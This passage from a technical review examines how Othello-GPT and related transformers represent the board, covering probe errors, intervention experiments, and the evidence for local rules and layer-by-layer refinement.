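| Nanda and colleagues: subtract "flipped" | 1.686 | 0.486 | 71% |

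The result for unreachable boards is especially useful because those boards can't have appeared in training, so memorisation can't explain why the network's predictions fit them.

In 2026, Lee and colleagues reported near-zero errors on 1,000 held-out positions, even when they changed several discs at once. They tried ten edit strengths for each disc in each position, and every combination of strengths when they changed several discs. If they counted only the best combination for each position, the result shows that some strength works, but the strength needed may vary between positions.

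Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) explain in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that a board readable from a network's activations need not affect its predictions. If one part of the activations contained the board and a separate part determined the output, a probe could read the board perfectly even though the network never used it. They call a representation causal if it determines some aspect of the output, and causally complete if it determines all of it.

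The interventions are good evidence that Othello-GPT's internal board state affects its predictions, including late in the game. They don't show that this board state is complete, and the same paper cites work suggesting that the network also uses brittle rules of thumb.

If the network represented D4 as black, its predictions should therefore usually change to match. But an intervention creates a wrong board on purpose, so it doesn't show how often a natural misreading comes from a wrong board in the network, a near-tie or a mistake by the probe.

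### Errors that disappear at the next layer

A wrong value at one layer may not last. In an example from Li and colleagues, an edit at layer 5 changed the colour of C4, but the probe read the original colour again by layer 6. The new colour persisted only after they repeated the edit at later layers.

One likely reason is that they edited only the latest position, so the next block's attention heads could still bring in information about the true board from earlier positions. Nanda and colleagues also found that they had to edit several layers to change the predictions. They suggest that the network may still use information from earlier layers or may repair its computation after an edit.

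An analyst should follow a misread square through all the later layers. If the probe reads it correctly again at the next layer, the network may have represented the wrong colour only briefly.

An error can also appear too late to affect the predicted moves. When Li and colleagues edited only the deepest layers, the probe read the new board but the predictions did not adapt, which they attributed to too little remaining computation. The same might happen with a natural error that first appears at layer 7 or 8. The move test would then point to a probe error even though the network had stored the wrong colour at the layer the probe read.

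Baldwin found a similar limit in his replica of Othello-GPT. He used the pseudo-inverse of the probe's matrix to turn a target board into a vector of 512 numbers, then overwrote the whole residual stream with it at one layer. In about 28,000 replacements, he measured how much probability the network gave to moves that were illegal on the new board. Replacements at layers 4 and 5 worked best, although the probe was most accurate at layer 6. After replacements at earlier layers, the board mostly reverted to the true one. Replacements at later layers seemed to remove information the network needed to find the legal moves. The layer where the probe reads the board most accurately may therefore not be the best layer for testing how the network uses the board.

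### When an edit changes the wrong disc

Baldwin also ran something close to the move test by accident. He changed A1 from white to black in a position where this should not have affected the legal moves. The directions for A1 and B2 overlap, so the edit also made the probe read B2 as black. The network then gave a low probability to B4, which was legal on the board he intended but not on the board the probe now read.

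In this case, the predictions followed a wrong board, and the probe correctly detected the mistake. The edit caused the error in this single example, so it doesn't show how often this happens naturally. But it shows that predicted moves can reveal a wrong disc.

The overlap also complicates a follow-up to the move test. If the network seems to treat D4 as black, an analyst could push D4 towards white and see whether the predictions improve. But the push might also change neighbouring discs, so the analyst would need to check the probe's reading of all 64 squares afterwards. Baldwin couldn't tell whether the overlap was in the network's representation or came from the probe learning that A1 and B2 often have the same colour.

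He found another source of wrong discs by editing the direction that represents whose turn it is. After he switched the next player from White to Black at layer 1, the network rebuilt the board over the following layers but got some of the colours wrong. In one example, it gave two illegal moves as much probability as the legal ones. A misread disc could therefore result from an earlier mistake about something else, and correcting the disc alone would not fix the cause.

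### Is there a second copy of the board?

If the network stored the board twice, a probe might misread one copy while the network used the other. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes a test for a second copy at layer 6. For each square, the researchers removed the two directions the probe depends on from the activations and trained a new linear probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which they describe as no better than chance.

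Choosing among three labels at random is right 33% of the time, but always answering "empty" would be right about 47% of the time over a full game. The researchers may have weighted the three labels equally, or the new probe may have been unable to learn a constant preference for "empty". Either way, a drop this large makes a complete second copy in linear form very unlikely at that layer.

This makes one kind of probe error less plausible but doesn't rule it out. The network could hold a second copy in a nonlinear form. Earlier positions also contain information about the board, which later blocks can use. The 33% is an average over all squares, and the original probe misread only 0.6% of them, so a second copy that existed only for those cases would barely change the average.

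### Why wrong squares rarely lead to illegal moves

Li and colleagues found an illegal top choice in only 0.01% of positions, while Garg found 34 in 58,992, or 0.06%. In positions after a forfeited turn, Garg's rate was 1.33%, about 23 times as high. That could reflect errors in tracking whose turn it is, but a single illegal choice in 75 positions would give the same rate.

Wrong readings of the board are much more common than illegal moves, affecting perhaps 9% to 26% of boards even with the best probe. A network can have the wrong colour for a disc and still choose a legal move, so this difference doesn't show that nearly all the wrong readings are probe errors.

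The two-move game shows why. This table assumes that the network misreads one disc, works out the legal moves correctly from the resulting board, and picks one of them at random:

| Misread disc | Legal moves missed | Illegal moves added | Chance of an illegal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | B3 | F4 | 1 in 5 |
| D4 | D3 | B4, F4 | 2 in 6 |
| E4 | F3 | B4 | 1 in 5 |
| C5 | none | B5 | 1 in 6 |
| D5 | B3, D3, F3 | none | 0 |
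| E5 | none | F5 | 1 in 6 |

Every disc affects the legal moves here, yet the average chance of an illegal choice is only 18%. Misreading D5 removes three of the five legal moves but leaves C3 and E3, which are both legal. A test that checks only the top choice would miss this error.

On fuller boards, many discs have no effect on the next player's legal moves. Even a disc that a move captures may not affect whether that move is legal. If a move traps two white discs and the network misreads the farther one as black, the move is still legal because it traps the nearer one. Li and colleagues measured how much each disc contributed to a prediction and found that when a move captured several discs, only the first one mattered.

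A move is legal if it captures along at least one line. In the two-move game, C3 traps C4 along row C and D4 along a diagonal. Misreading D4 removes the diagonal capture, but C3 is still legal because it captures C4 along the row.

These effects can explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it in the opening. If 9% of boards had a wrong disc and each error led to an illegal move 18% of the time, the network would choose an illegal move in 1.6% of positions, over 25 times Garg's rate. Later in the game, errors could lead to illegal moves much less often than 18% of the time. The low rate of illegal moves therefore limits how often the network can use a badly wrong board, but we can't tell from it what share of the remaining errors comes from the probe.

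Comparing the full set of predicted moves with the legal moves on each candidate board would be much more sensitive than checking only the model's top choice. For example, it would detect the missing moves after an error on D5, which the top choice can't reveal.

### Do Othello models learn boards or sets of legal moves?

A network might represent only as much of the board as it needs to find the legal moves. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) present evidence for this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained networks on new tasks and looked at how the networks generalised, rather than reading a fixed network's activations.

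They call their method an inductive bias probe, but it is not a classifier like the probes discussed so far. For each new task, they gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, so different move lists that led to the same board had the same label. They then fine-tuned a copy of the network (continued its training) on 100 labelled examples and recorded its outputs for other move lists. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels.

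If the network generalises by boards, it should give the same output for two move lists that reach the same board. For lists that reach different boards, its outputs should often differ across the 100 tasks. Vafa and colleagues measured both:

respecting boards = P(same output | same board)

distinguishing boards = 1 − P(same output | different boards)

They rescaled the results so that 1 is ideal and 0 means the outputs are uninformative. They used ten-move openings that were all reorderings of one another, so that a network could not score well just by recognising reordered move lists.

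| Transformer | Respecting boards | Distinguishing boards |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the new task | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| First trained to predict Othello moves | 0.703 | 0.624 |

Training the transformer to predict Othello moves did not make it better at treating identical boards alike, and made it worse at telling different boards apart. Yet its top-ranked move was legal 99.9% of the time before fine-tuning.

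Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network was grouping boards by their legal moves. They split the pairs of different boards into those with the same legal moves and those with different ones. The transformer scored 0.458 on the first group and 0.625 on the second, so it was more likely to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same moves. The other four network types they tested showed the same pattern.

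They also fine-tuned a network to output the board itself. Even when it got some squares wrong, the reconstructed board often had the same legal moves as the true one. They conclude that the network often recovers "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves. If Othello-GPT does the same, many of the remaining errors could be in the model itself and have no effect on its predictions.

Grouping boards by legal moves explains very little of the transformer's low overall score. That score is 0.624, almost the same as the 0.625 for pairs of boards with different legal moves, so pairs with the same legal moves can make up only about 1% of the total. Most of the failures to distinguish boards must have another cause.

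Boards with the same legal moves may also look more alike. A network with a perfect representation of every square could still produce similar outputs for boards that differ by only one disc. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing pairs of boards that differ on the same number of squares, including some pairs that share the same legal moves and some that don't.

The amount of fine-tuning also affects the scores. With 500 examples instead of 100, the transformer's score for distinguishing boards rose from 0.624 to 0.853, while its score for respecting boards fell from 0.703 to 0.578. These scores therefore depend partly on how the network learns the new task, and don't directly measure the accuracy of its board.

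Other results in the same paper suggest that the network had learned a lot about the board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict which colour had more discs, it reached 95.6% accuracy if it had first been trained to predict Othello moves, compared with 75.4% if it had not. A set of legal moves does not directly show how many discs each colour has, so information about the board probably helped.

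The experiment also used different networks from the one Li and colleagues trained. Its transformer was larger than Othello-GPT, with 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 numbers, and fine-tuning then changed its weights. The scores for respecting and distinguishing boards came only from openings. The results are about how these networks adapt to new tasks, so they don't contradict the finding that a probe can read nearly the whole board from Othello-GPT.

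The interventions are the strongest evidence against the idea that Othello-GPT represents only sets of legal moves. A stored list of legal moves would not explain why changing one disc in the represented board makes the network predict the moves legal on the new board, even if no game could reach it.

But this reply covers only some of the discs. Li and colleagues and Lee and colleagues chose edits that changed the legal moves, since otherwise they could not have measured success. Their results therefore can't show whether the network represents discs just as well when they don't affect the legal moves. Probe accuracy is better evidence, because a probe that reads 99.6% of all squares correctly must also read most of those discs correctly. Vafa and colleagues would answer that a probe's ability to read a disc doesn't prove that the network uses it.

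The move test also fails for irrelevant discs, because the legal moves are the same whichever colour the disc is. An analyst could try editing a second disc so that the misread disc's colour does affect which moves are legal. If the network then predicted moves that were legal only with the wrong colour, the error would probably be in the network. Lee and colleagues' edits of several discs suggest that this is feasible, but the analyst would have to check that the edit had not also changed the misread disc.

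## What the errors suggest about how the board is computed

If some of the remaining errors come from the network's own board, their pattern should depend on how the network computes that board. A method that replays the game move by move would get different discs wrong than one that adds up many rough clues.

### The limit on serial computation

Othello-GPT computes the boards for all positions in parallel, so it can't update one board after each move as an ordinary program would. In block n, the attention heads at one position read the earlier positions' residual streams at layer n − 1. If the board at position 30 isn't complete until layer 6, position 31 can't use it before block 7.

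If applying one move takes one block, the network needs the right board at position t − 1 and layer n − 1 to have the right board at position t and layer n. This chain of dependencies reaches the embedding after n steps, so at layer n the network can have the right board for only the first n moves, and eight blocks would cover eight moves. Nanda and colleagues also note in a footnote that a recursive computation would take as many layers as the longest game has moves.

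One block could in principle apply several moves, but it would have to apply seven or eight on average to get through 59. The network could also combine moves into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on, which takes only six rounds for up to 64 moves. But the effect of two moves on a disc depends on the rest of the board, so the network would have to represent what each pair does on every board where the two moves might occur.

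This limit affects colours but not occupancy, which the first block's attention heads can supply in one step. The working note *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* describes the same mechanism.

### Three accounts

Wong considered step-by-step updating for his 6×6 replica and called it the inductive theory. Write a square as +1 if it is "theirs", −1 if it is "mine" and 0 if it is empty, always from the point of view of the player about to move. One move then changes it as follows:

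now = before + 2 × captured + placed

Here "captured" is 1 for a disc the move flips, and "placed" is 1 for the new disc. In the sample game, Black's move at D3 changes D4 from −1 to +1 and D3 from 0 to +1.

If the network worked this way, it would need to represent the previous board and the captured discs. Wong's probes could read both. But the previous board would be readable even if the network never used it. The equation can be rearranged:

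before = now − 2 × captured − placed

Linear probes can read all three terms on the right, so a linear probe could recover the previous board by subtraction. Wong doubted the theory for another reason. It would require 31 layers to cover a 6×6 game, but his accuracy curves suggested that the network needed about five.

He then proposed a "conditional" theory, in which the network computes the simplest facts about each square in parallel, as early as it can, and combines them later. The network might first mark every square that a move could capture, weighted by how likely the capture is, and then rule out the empty ones. He trained many probes to look for such features but found most of them unhelpful, so this theory remains largely untested.

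In a 2024 post on a "bag of heuristics", Lin and colleagues proposed that the network adds up many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. A rule only has to be right most of the time, because other rules can outweigh it when it is wrong.

The third account is gradual refinement. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network forms a rough board early and improves it with each block.

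| Account | Where errors should be most common | What should happen from layer to layer |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step updating | positions with more moves than the network has blocks | the board after n moves becomes right at layer n |
| Many local rules | arrangements of discs where most of the rules that apply are wrong | a square's estimate can move in either direction |
| Gradual refinement | discs whose colour depends on many other discs | most estimates improve, and the unfinished ones remain as errors |

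The last two accounts are compatible, because a network could refine its board by applying more local rules in each block. Local rules describe what single neurons and heads contribute, and refinement is how the sum of those contributions changes.

Strict step-by-step updating conflicts with the measured accuracies. After one block, the network would have the right board only for the first move. For later positions, it could do little better than Garg's no-flip baseline, which gets 81% of squares right. But the probes of Nanda and colleagues reach 90.9% after one block, if the layer numbers in their table are one too low, as they appear to be. That is about half the baseline's error rate.

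The network could still update the board in a looser way. At each position, it could read unfinished boards from earlier positions and apply recent moves to them, so that the boards at all positions improve together. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* cites work by Maar (2025) on "flip" circuits that carry changes of ownership from one position to later ones. With this kind of updating, errors should persist, because if the network misrepresents a disc at one position, later positions may copy the mistake until another move captures the disc.

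### One local rule

The most detailed evidence for local rules is *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a working note that Lin and colleagues link to. Its author looked for a square whose estimate changed sharply between layers and found C4, at the sixth move of a game. The probe gave C4 about equal chances of being "mine" and "theirs" at layer 1, then correctly classified it as "theirs" at layer 2.

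The second block's MLP was responsible for most of the change. It contributed −0.77 along the direction for "C4 is mine", against +0.19 from the attention heads. One of its neurons, number 421, pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The author summarises its behaviour as a rule:

if A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, push B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs"

The condition on B4 depends on neuron 377 in the first block. When B4 is empty, neuron 377 fires and keeps neuron 421 off. When B4 has been played, three attention heads in the first block send a strong negative signal that keeps neuron 377 from firing. The author expected a similar mechanism for C4 but didn't look for it.

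The rule makes sense because a move at A4 often captures discs in the column below it. But the move may capture only along row A or a diagonal, leaving the column unchanged. Suppose Black plays A4. White moves next, so black discs are "theirs" and white discs are "mine".

| B4, C4, D4 before the move | Flips in column 4 | Correct labels afterwards | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| white, white, black | B4, C4 | theirs, theirs, theirs | right on all three |
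| white, black, white | B4 | theirs, theirs, mine | wrong on D4 |
| black, white, white | none | theirs, mine, mine | wrong on C4 and D4 |
| white, white, white (E4 also white, F4 empty) | none | mine, mine, mine | wrong on all three |
| empty, white, black | none | empty, mine, theirs | none, because the neuron stays off |

The author checked the rule in 50 games. In 13 of them, at least one of B4 and C4 did not end up as "theirs" after A4. In six of the 13, one of the two squares was empty, and the neuron stayed off. In the other seven, at least one was "mine", and the neuron fired anyway. The neuron fired in 44 games in total, making 88 pushes on B4 and C4. Nine of those pushes were wrong, so the rule was right about 90% of the time on those two squares. The count leaves out D4, where the rule can also be wrong.

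All nine squares were eventually read correctly. The table converts the note's layer numbers to the ones used here. "Unclear" means that neither "mine" nor "theirs" had a probability above 0.8.

| Move | Square | Read as "theirs" | Unclear | First read as "mine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | B4 | layer 1 | layers 2–3 | layer 4 |
| 12 | C4 | – | layers 1–3 | layer 4 |
| 26 | B4 and C4 | layer 3 | layer 4 | layer 5 |
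| 36 | C4 | layer 2 | layer 3 | layer 4 |
| 41 | C4 | – | layer 1 | layer 2 |
| 51 | C4 | layer 3 | layer 4 | layer 5 |
| 55 | C4 | – | layers 1–3 | layer 4 |
| 58 | C4 | layer 1 | layers 2–3 | layer 4 |

The author says that the network takes longer to reach the right colour when the neuron misfires. That is plausible, but the neuron can't cause every wrong reading in the table, because it is in the second block and two squares already read "theirs" at layer 1. Both readings moved towards the right answer in the same block as the misfire. At move 41, C4 was right by layer 2 despite the misfire. To show that the misfires cause the delays, someone would have to switch the neuron off and see whether the right reading comes sooner.

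Later blocks corrected all of these misfires, so none of them is a remaining error. An error would remain only if the corrections also failed.

The rule also explains only part of the one change the author traced. Neuron 421 supplied about 37% of the push on C4, and about 60% of its activation came from the signal that A4 had just been played. Multiplying the two gives 22%, within the note's estimate of 20–25%. Two other neurons that push several squares below A4 supplied another 30% of the MLP's direct contribution.

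This neuron's rule also leaves a larger gap. It applies only at the position where A4 has just been played, but the network still needs the colours of B4 and C4 ten moves later. Later positions presumably collect the result through attention. Nanda saw that the MLPs mainly affected discs that the latest move had captured, and suggested that the MLPs might work out captures while the attention heads collect the results.

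Later positions can first read this neuron's output in block 3. If the network corrects a misfire only at layer 5, heads in blocks 3 to 5 can still read the uncorrected output, and only those in blocks 6 to 8 can read the corrected version. A misfire could therefore cause errors at later positions even if the network corrected it at the position where it happened, though nobody has tested this.

### Estimates that rise and fall between layers

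Lin and colleagues also tracked all 64 squares through the layers in many positions. The probability that a square was "theirs" often rose in one block and fell in another. They took this as a sign that the network adds up rules that are usually but not always right.

However, they used Nanda's probe for every layer, though it was trained only on the stream after the seventh block (layer 7 here, "layer 6" in their numbering). They acknowledge that a separate probe for each layer might give different results. Nanda found that his probe also worked well at layer 5 but less well at layers 4 and 8. Most of the delays in the table above are at layers 1 to 4, where the probe is least reliable. Some of the apparent confusion could come from applying a late-layer probe to early activations.

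Small changes in the underlying scores can also produce large changes in the probabilities. If we ignore "empty", a probability of 0.8 corresponds to a score difference of only ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.4, while the scores for "mine" and "theirs" typically end up about 7 apart. A square can therefore go from "theirs" to "unclear" and back with little change in its scores.

Nanda and colleagues trained a new probe for each layer, which avoids the mismatch. This table uses their figures with the layer numbers corrected. The third column is each error rate divided by the one before it, and the last is the share of the no-flip baseline's errors that the network has removed.

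| Layer | Squares wrong | Compared with the layer before | Baseline errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | – | 52% |
| 2 | 5.2% | 57% | 73% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 54% | 85% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 61% | 91% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 59% | 95% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 60% | 97% |
| 7 | 0.4% | 67% | 98% |
| 8 | 0.5% | 125% | 97% |

Each block from the second to the seventh removes between a third and a half of the remaining errors, so no single block completes the board. The scores for flipped discs rise over the same layers, so the network starts computing the board before it has finished computing the flips. Nanda and colleagues also found that the probes for different layers point in similar directions, as expected if each block adds to a running total instead of storing the board in a new form.

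This is good evidence that successive layers refine the board on average, but individual squares could still get worse. Between layers 3 and 4, the error rate falls from 2.8% to 1.7%. The fourth block could have corrected 1.1% of squares and spoiled none, or corrected 2.1% and spoiled 1%. The second case would support Lin and colleagues' account of conflicting rules. Tracking individual squares with a separate probe at each layer would show which happened.

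Du and colleagues also found that accuracy rises with depth in a model they trained themselves. Their feature maps are also consistent with the model refining its estimates from layer to layer, but don't measure how the estimate for a given square changes.

### Finding legal moves is a separate stage

Most of the neurons that researchers have explained in Othello-GPT compute which moves are legal once the board is available. The A4 rule belongs to the earlier stage, in which the model computes the board from the moves.

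Lin and colleagues looked for neurons that detect the patterns that make a move legal, such as an empty square followed by one opposing disc and one of the player's own. They found 610 neurons that each detect a set of patterns with an F1 score above 0.99. In the fifth to seventh blocks, neurons tied to a single move covered 75.2% of all patterns at that threshold. When they included all neurons and lowered the threshold to 0.9, coverage rose to 90.6%.

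These percentages are probably too low. Lin and colleagues count 1,036 patterns in total, which is the number of possible lines from all 64 squares. But 76 of those patterns start from one of the four centre squares, which are never empty. Excluding them leaves 960 patterns and raises the 90.6% to about 98%.

Switching off pattern neurons in the fourth to seventh blocks lowered the probability of the matching move by an average of 1.5%, but doing so in the eighth block raised it by 15%. Lin and colleagues suggest that the last block lowers the probabilities of legal moves to keep them even, since the network was trained on games with random moves.

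In 2025, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* extended this work with decision trees, which predict a neuron's activation from a short series of yes-or-no tests. The tests covered the contents of each square, the latest move and the discs it flipped. In the sixth block, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons (45%). Each prediction used at most four tests, but a capture of three discs involves five squares, so the trees may miss neurons that detect longer captures.

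The researchers then tested whether the neurons do what the trees describe. For each playable square, they picked two patterns that make a move there legal and switched off the neurons that respond to one of them. The move's probability fell by 0.057 on average when that pattern was present, and by 0.031 when only the other pattern, the control, was present. The contrast was sharper when they excluded the 12 squares around the centre. On the remaining squares, the probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, against 0.76% for the control.

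The neurons do affect the moves they seem to detect, but in most cases the move kept much of its probability without them. The researchers conclude that other mechanisms also contribute. Nanda suggests that the redundancy may come from the use of dropout in training, which disables random parts of the network and so favors backup mechanisms.

When the researchers replaced the well-explained neurons with the corresponding decision trees, the predictions stayed accurate. Removing the neurons reduced accuracy much more, especially in the sixth and seventh blocks. This shows that rules can replace much of the second stage, but it provides little evidence about the first, where errors in the board arise.

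The decision trees are also less suited to the first stage. They take the true board as input, while early neurons receive only the moves and a partly computed board. A neuron that responds to who played F4 several moves ago could follow a simple rule that the trees can't express. So the low number of well-explained neurons in early blocks is weak evidence against local rules there.

However, rules can describe much of an early block in a smaller model. In a master's thesis on 6×6 Othello, Zhang (2026) replaced each MLP with a transcoder, a substitute network that splits the MLP's work into many features, few of which are active at once. In the first block, decision trees built from hand-made facts about the game matched 58.1% of the features with an F1 score above 0.99. This doesn't show that rules are enough to produce the whole board.

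In one example from the first stage, the 2025 study ranked neurons by how well they detect a flip on G2 and examined the top four. Two write "G2 is theirs" into the residual stream, as a board-updating rule should. The other two do not, so a neuron can detect a flip without helping to compute the board.

### Changing the rules of the game

*MetaOthello* tests whether networks can learn boards that follow different rules by training networks of the same depth and width on standard Othello and several variants. In NoMidFlip, a capture flips only the two outermost discs of the trapped line. In DelFlank, captured discs disappear, and a move is legal if it is next to one of the player's own discs.

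Linear probes for "mine", "theirs" and "empty" worked for every variant. The networks' predictions were close to ideal too, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is random guessing:

| Training game | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.995 |
| NoMidFlip | 0.988 |
| DelFlank | 0.997 |

This shows that a readable board doesn't depend on the exact flipping rule of Othello. It doesn't distinguish between the three accounts, because a network trained on NoMidFlip could learn new local rules, a different update or a different series of refinements. The lower score for NoMidFlip may mean that its flips are harder to compute, because whether a disc turns over depends on its place in the line. But the scores measure predicted moves, and DelFlank may do well because its legal moves are easier to find.

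Networks trained on both standard Othello and NoMidFlip are more informative. Many move lists are legal in both games but lead to different boards. The fourth block's MLP adds a signal mainly on squares where the two boards differ (2.16 on average, against almost zero elsewhere). The network therefore seems to build a shared board and then adjust the squares that differ, which resembles refinement. But training on two games creates the need for this adjustment, so a network trained on one game may not have an equivalent.

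The NoMidFlip probe's accuracy on the disputed squares was highest at layer 5 and fell steadily as the game went on. All three accounts would predict this decline, since more moves give more chances for mistakes.

In the network trained on both standard Othello and DelFlank, probes read the DelFlank board much less accurately than the standard one. Some move lists are legal in both games, but those longer than about 12 moves almost never come up in random DelFlank games. On these lists, the DelFlank probe got only about 67% of squares right at layer 5, against 99% for the standard probe. Pushing the layer 2 activations towards DelFlank raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy to 77.4%.

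A network with an exact procedure for DelFlank should have recovered the whole board once it switched to the right game. The partial recovery could mean that the network's methods work only on typical DelFlank games, as one would expect of local rules, or that the push did not switch the game completely. Either way, the failure mainly concerns which game the network is following, so it is poor evidence about the errors of a network trained only on Othello.

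### Which errors separate the accounts

Accuracy by layer and move number is the clearest evidence so far of how the network computes the board. If the network updated the board strictly step by step, nearly every board after the eighth move would be unfinished, but the measured boards are far too accurate for that. Accuracy improves steadily from layer to layer, which supports the idea that the network refines the board across layers, and the A4 rule shows one way it could do this.

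The drop in accuracy late in the game is consistent with every account, because more moves mean more updates, more chances for local rules to clash and more dependencies for the network to resolve. Higher error rates in the centre than in the corners, if someone finds them, would not help much to tell the accounts apart either, because discs in the centre flip more often and are harder to track by any method. The same is true of higher error rates on long captures. The gap between "mine" and "theirs" that Wong found also has several possible explanations, although rules like the A4 one, which push discs towards "theirs", could contribute to it.

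A breakdown of errors by number of flips would be more useful. The A4 rule pushes a disc towards "theirs" whatever colour it was before, so it works without a count of earlier flips. If most of the network's rules work like this, errors should not show the steep rise with number of flips that flip counting predicts.

If the model uses local rules, and a certain arrangement of a few discs causes the same neurons to respond wrongly each time, the probe should misread the same square whenever that arrangement comes up, even in games that otherwise have little in common. Under the looser form of updating, an error should instead depend on the disc's history and tend to follow an error on the same disc one move earlier. Rough local rules can also make errors persist to some extent, because consecutive boards are so similar. Comparing positions with the same local arrangement but different histories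 would help distinguish the two explanations.

Late in the game, legal moves sometimes appear before the finished board. This is evidence against a strict division into two stages, but it doesn't show how the network computes the colours. The finding by Vafa and colleagues that networks tend to group boards by their legal moves doesn't show this either.

A low average error doesn't rule out a collection of local rules, because rough rules can be accurate together. Suppose five independent rules vote on a disc, and each is right 90% of the time, like the A4 rule on B4 and C4. The majority is wrong only if at least three of them are:

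10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.86%

This is within the 0.75% to 1.1% range estimated earlier for the best probes. With seven such rules, the error falls to 0.27%. Real rules share some of their inputs and will often be wrong together, so the network would need more rules, or more accurate ones. But it has 2,048 MLP neurons in every block, enough for many such rules.

The rules could also fail completely on rare arrangements, which an exact procedure would get right, without raising the average error rate much. If they always gave the wrong colour in an arrangement that affects one disc in 200, this would add only 0.5 percentage points to the error rate per disc.

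The most likely explanation so far is that Othello-GPT computes the board with many local rules that gradually refine a shared estimate. The evidence is still thin, because researchers have traced only one colour rule in detail, and it accounts for about a fifth of one change on one square.
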